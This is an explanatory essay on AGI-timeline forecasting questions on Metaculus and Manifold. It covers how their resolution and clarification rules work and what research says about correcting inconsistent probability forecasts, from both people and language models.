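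An unseen exam is a fair test of whether a model has memorised the answers. On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one trader similarly accepted testing a new model on the latest competition, as long as the model had not seen the questions. But the SAT limit also tests whether a system can do well after seeing very few examples. A model trained on thousands of old SAT papers could pass a new one without showing that ability.

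The creator of Manifold's market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 relied on judgement to resolve it, so the market could resolve YES even if nobody attempted the Loebner test. This meant the market could always reach a result, but it no longer measured the same thing as the Metaculus question it cited.

Explicitly tying the gap question to the weak AGI question would make clear where the gap starts, but it could also change the meaning of existing forecasts. For example, a forecaster might expect weak AGI in September 2027, general AI in November 2030 and superintelligence in March 2033. If they had been measuring the gap from general AI, their answer would be 28 months. If Metaculus then told forecasters to count from weak AGI, that answer would have to rise to 66 months. Anyone who missed the announcement would still have their old answer on record, even though it no longer matched their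 beliefs.

Metaculus's clarification policy puts fairness to existing forecasters first. Administrators are most willing to clarify a question when it opened recently, when its criteria conflict, or when they can add detail without substantially changing its meaning. Writing out the Loebner format fits this policy best, and dropping the SAT limit fits it worst, since the limit may be why some people chose late dates. Users have a better chance of getting any of these problems fixed if they raise them while the questions are open, because Metaculus asks for stronger evidence afterwards.

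For larger changes, Metaculus could open a new question and leave the old one unchanged. The old forecasts would keep their meaning, and the new question could have current tests and a clause linking it to general AI from the start. But it would start without the people who have already answered the weak AGI question, so the two forecasts could differ just because different people made them.

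## Does correcting inconsistent forecasts make them more accurate?

Replacing inconsistent forecasts with the nearest consistent ones improves their combined score however the questions resolve, but it can make any individual forecast less accurate. In experiments, researchers found a clear gain when they scored all the linked forecasts together, but a small or unreliable one when they scored only the question they had started with. Correcting forecasts of AGI dates would change little, because few of the conflicts between them break a strict rule.

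### The nearest consistent forecasts

Suppose a crowd gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 and superintelligence a 50% chance, and superintelligence can't come first. The nearest consistent forecasts are the probabilities a (for AGI) and s (for superintelligence) that minimise

(a − 0.40)² + (s − 0.50)², with s ≤ a.

The smallest change that satisfies the constraint sets both forecasts to their average, 45%. The next table shows the sum of the two forecasts' squared errors, so lower is better.

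| What arrives by 2030 | 40% and 50% | 45% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| AGI only | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Both | 0.610 | 0.605 |

The corrected pair scores better in every row. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved more generally that for any inconsistent set of forecasts, some consistent set has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. The theorem holds for every proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they believe. It also shows that no consistent set beats another consistent set in every outcome, so it can't be used to choose between them.

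The guarantee applies to the total, so an individual forecast can still get worse. If neither system arrives, the correction has moved the AGI forecast the wrong way, from 40% to 45%. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, using an election example with the same numbers. The correction would improve both forecasts if the right probabilities were 50% for AGI and 40% for superintelligence. If they were 40% and 30%, it would make an already correct AGI forecast less accurate.

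Someone who trusts one forecast more can give it a larger weight. With weights w₁ for AGI and w₂ for superintelligence, both probabilities become

(w₁ × 40% + w₂ × 50%) ÷ (w₁ + w₂).

Giving the AGI forecast three times as much weight as the other moves both to 42.5%. Weighting by the number of forecasters, 1,800 for the AGI forecast and 357 for the other, moves both to 41.7%. But the guarantee then applies only to a total that uses the same weights. If both systems arrive, moving both forecasts to 42.5% worsens the unweighted total from 0.610 to 0.661. Choosing the weights requires judging which forecast is better, and that can't be inferred from the inconsistency itself.

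The nearest consistent value also depends on the scoring rule. Metaculus uses logarithmic scores, for which that value is the average of the forecasts' log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), converted back to a probability. For forecasts of 40% and 50%, this gives 44.9%, almost the same as the 45% under squared distance. For 1% and 10%, it gives 3.2%, compared with 5.5% under squared distance, so the choice of rule could matter for small risks such as extinction.

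### Correcting people's forecasts

Plain averaging doesn't remove inconsistency when forecasters are inconsistent or answer different questions. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues (2006) therefore averaged the forecasts for each event and looked for the nearest consistent set, giving more weight to events that more people had forecast. Because an exact solution takes too long for large panels, their method corrects small groups of events in turn, such as "p", "q" and "p and q", and repeats until the forecasts converge, which took at most ten rounds.

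They tested it on five existing data sets with 160 people in total. Each person gave probabilities for 34 events, including 24 combinations such as "p and q" or "p or not q". The table shows the average Brier scores.

| Topic | People | Original | Each person corrected | Plain average | Average corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks (business students) | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
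| Economic indicators (students) | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| First basketball game (fans) | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Second basketball game (fans) | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| House prices and pollution (homeowners) | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Correcting each person's forecasts cut the score by 9–19%, and correcting the average cut it by 3–14% compared with plain averaging. Because the scores cover all the linked events, the mathematics guarantees the direction of these gains, and only their size is a finding. A second measure, the average probability given to events that happened minus the average given to events that didn't, has no such guarantee. Pooling and correcting raised this difference in four of the five data sets and left it unchanged in the other, which is better evidence that the corrected forecasts were more informative.

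In 2008 the same group published *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, a fuller version for panels whose members skip questions, and reported gains competitive with those of rival methods. Forecasters on Metaculus also normally skip questions.

### Giving consistent people more weight

A pool can also favour the people whose own answers fit together. Karvetski and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked 58 psychology undergraduates about 60 general-knowledge topics. For each topic, the students gave probabilities for four statements, such as:

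- Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon.
- Neil Armstrong was not the first man on the moon.
- Buzz Aldrin was the first man on the moon.
- Either Armstrong or Aldrin was the first man on the moon.

The fourth probability should equal the sum of the first and third. The researchers corrected each student's answers and gave more weight to students whose answers had needed less correction. This improved accuracy by up to 30% compared with equal weights.

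One common formula weights each person's forecasts by e^(−β × distance), where distance is how far their answers are from the nearest consistent set, and a larger β penalizes inconsistency more. Someone who gave AGI a 40% chance and superintelligence 50% would be about 0.07 away. Their forecasts would get about half the weight of a consistent forecaster's if β were 10, and less than a thousandth if β were 100.

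Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed the students' answers with three such formulas and found that weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4%. Weighting worked best for the 30 students who saw the statements on each topic far apart, separated by all the other topics. Students who knew the answer were consistent anyway, while those who were guessing couldn't remember their earlier guesses. The other 28 students saw the four statements on a topic together, so even those who were guessing could make their answers consistent, and consistency was a weaker sign of knowledge.

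This result complicates the case for Metaculus question groups, because seeing linked questions together would make a consistent order a weaker sign of knowledge.

Weighting students by their consistency on the other 59 topics helped only slightly when the statements were spaced out, and hardly at all when they were together. Consistency therefore seems to indicate knowledge of a particular topic more than general forecasting skill. Very harsh weighting sometimes let someone who was consistent, certain and wrong dominate the pooled forecast.

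Other evidence on people is mixed:

- *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, published in 2011, used nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 US election, and found that weighting by consistency improved accuracy.
- Several studies from the 1980s and 1990s found no steady relation between consistency and accuracy. Collins and colleagues argue that they were too small to detect one.
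- *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) rebuilt forecasts from people's answers to component questions in four ways. One of them enforced consistency and still did worse than simply asking for the forecast.
- In *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, people who first predicted details of a baseball game, such as the number of hits, became worse at predicting the winner.

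The baseball result suggests that asking AGI forecasters more questions to measure their consistency could make their forecasts worse. Questions about the model Ferrari or the Atari game might distract them from better evidence about when AGI will arrive.

### Checking language models

Language models make these experiments much cheaper, because they will answer thousands of linked questions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built an automatic test:

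1. They collected questions from Manifold and Metaculus and generated others from news articles.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, turned these into sets with a known logical relation, such as a question and its opposite, or two questions and their combination.
3. Another call to a model rejected sets that didn't have the intended relation.
4. Each forecasting model answered every question separately.
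5. The researchers calculated how far the answers broke the relation.

The researchers mainly measured inconsistency by treating the answers as prices set by a market maker that uses Hanson's logarithmic rule. The size of a violation is the largest profit that an imaginary trader could guarantee. If a market maker with a $1 subsidy gave 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, it would lose about one cent. The researchers counted a violation of one cent or more as a failure. The market maker would lose the same amount with the 40% and 50% in the AGI example.

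The study compared these violations with Brier scores on questions that had resolved by August 2024. A positive correlation in the next table means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Order (one event implies another) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
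| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |

The check on conditional forecasts was the best predictor of accuracy, while the order check, which matters most for AGI dates, was much weaker. The study also tested a limited selection of models and left out those that did worse than random guessing. Part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy probably reflects general ability, since the models' error rates on MMLU also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38.

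All of those questions resolved within months. To test longer-range forecasts, Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions that resolve in 2028 and built 3,000 consistency checks from them. Once the answers are known, researchers can check whether consistency measured years in advance still correlates with accuracy.

The same study tested whether making forecasts more consistent would improve them. Its ArbitrageForecaster took a question, generated a linked one, asked GPT-4o mini for both probabilities, adjusted them to be consistent, and returned the adjusted probability for the original question. Repeating this up to four times made the forecasts more consistent on the checks it was correcting, but didn't reliably improve either consistency on other checks or accuracy.

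That result is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees a better total for a question and its linked question together. ArbitrageForecaster kept only the answer to the first question, and that answer can get worse while the other improves. A forecaster can also pass a few checks easily without knowing anything. For example, answering 50% to everything is perfectly consistent for every event and its opposite.

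### What later experiments found

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reported that most models were reliable on nested and mutually exclusive outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found plenty of inconsistency with a harder test in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked 15 models 14 linked questions about a stock's return on the next day, each in a separate session, for 100 combinations of stock and date. An imaginary trader could make a guaranteed profit of 0.2 cents per dollar staked against the most consistent model and 20 cents against the least consistent. (The AGI example would give the trader 5 cents.) Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' rankings on consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which could improve both measures.

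When Andrews and Sarkar asked one model all 14 questions together, its inconsistency almost disappeared. Irrelevant remarks, including one that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made the inconsistency worse. Inconsistency can therefore come from how someone asks the questions, as well as from a poor understanding of the subject.

The correlation between consistency and accuracy also doesn't show which causes the other. Becoming more accurate may make a forecaster more consistent. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites a 2025 experiment in which training a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions made it more consistent, although the training didn't target consistency. General ability may also improve both. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models revise their probabilities more coherently. Either explanation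 could account for the correlation even if forcing a weak forecaster to be consistent didn't make its forecasts more accurate.

Direct tests of the nearest-consistent correction gave small or uneven gains. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applied it to a language model's beliefs about facts. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a statement and its opposite, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases. For the paraphrases, making the two answers agree tended to move a near-random estimate further from the truth.

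Yuan and colleagues ran the fullest comparison of ways to revise forecasts, using 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model with web search, forecast each question and a few linked ones. The researchers then revised the forecasts in different ways and scored accuracy only on the original questions.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in order violations |
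|---|---|---|
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Model trained to revise forecasts using their reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Same, without the reasoning | −2.7% | −79% |
| Same, without training for consistency | −9.7% | −37% |
| Same, with repeated forecasts in place of linked questions | −8.9% | −50% |

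The two methods that removed every violation were among the least accurate. The trained model was the most accurate overall, but the last two rows suggest that consistency wasn't the reason. It was about as accurate without a penalty for inconsistency, and nearly as accurate when it was given no linked questions. Removing the written reasoning behind the forecasts eliminated most of its gain in accuracy.

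### Would it help with AGI dates?

The main argument for using consistency here is that it can be checked before the questions close. Andrews and Sarkar showed that this works at long range. They asked about stock returns two, five and ten years ahead and found guaranteed profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar.

A low violation is still weak evidence of accuracy. For example, a forecaster who is certain that weak AGI will arrive in 2100, general AI in 2101 and superintelligence in 2102 passes every order check, even if those dates are far off. Metaculus's medians for weak and general AI were also in the right order in both 2022 and 2023, but both dates moved so much between those years that at least one pair was badly wrong.

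Correction also requires a real inconsistency, and there are few among the AGI forecasts. Metaculus has no forecast of the superintelligence date to check against the weak AGI date and the gap between the two. The oracle and gap forecasts were only about two percentage points out of order in October 2025, so correcting them would move each by about one point. If forecasters had a far stronger oracle in mind, the correction would only add error.

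The clearest candidate for correction is Metaculus's two conflicting forecasts of a year of 30% growth, which implied chances of at least 50% and at most 25%. Minimizing the squared distance from these figures would set both at 37.5%, while weighting by the number of forecasters (114 and 52) would give about 42%. If the people who expect slow growth are right, either correction would make the lower forecast, the more accurate of the two, worse. Readers who see only the corrected number also wouldn't learn that the two crowds disagree, which is the most useful information in the original pair.

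Weighting AGI forecasters by their consistency seems harder to justify than weighting students that way. Some students gave consistent answers because they knew who first walked on the moon, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about when AGI will arrive. Consistency may therefore mostly identify forecasters who are careful with probabilities or who have a simple, confident story. Metaculus could use each person's private forecasts to test whether this weighting improves accuracy on linked AI questions that resolve within a year or two, such as questions about benchmark scores at successive dates.

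Until then, an inconsistency is more useful for prompting questions than for adjusting the forecasts by formula. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the reasoning behind the forecasts helped far more than the arithmetic used to reconcile them. For the growth forecasts, that would mean asking people from both crowds to answer both questions and explain the difference.
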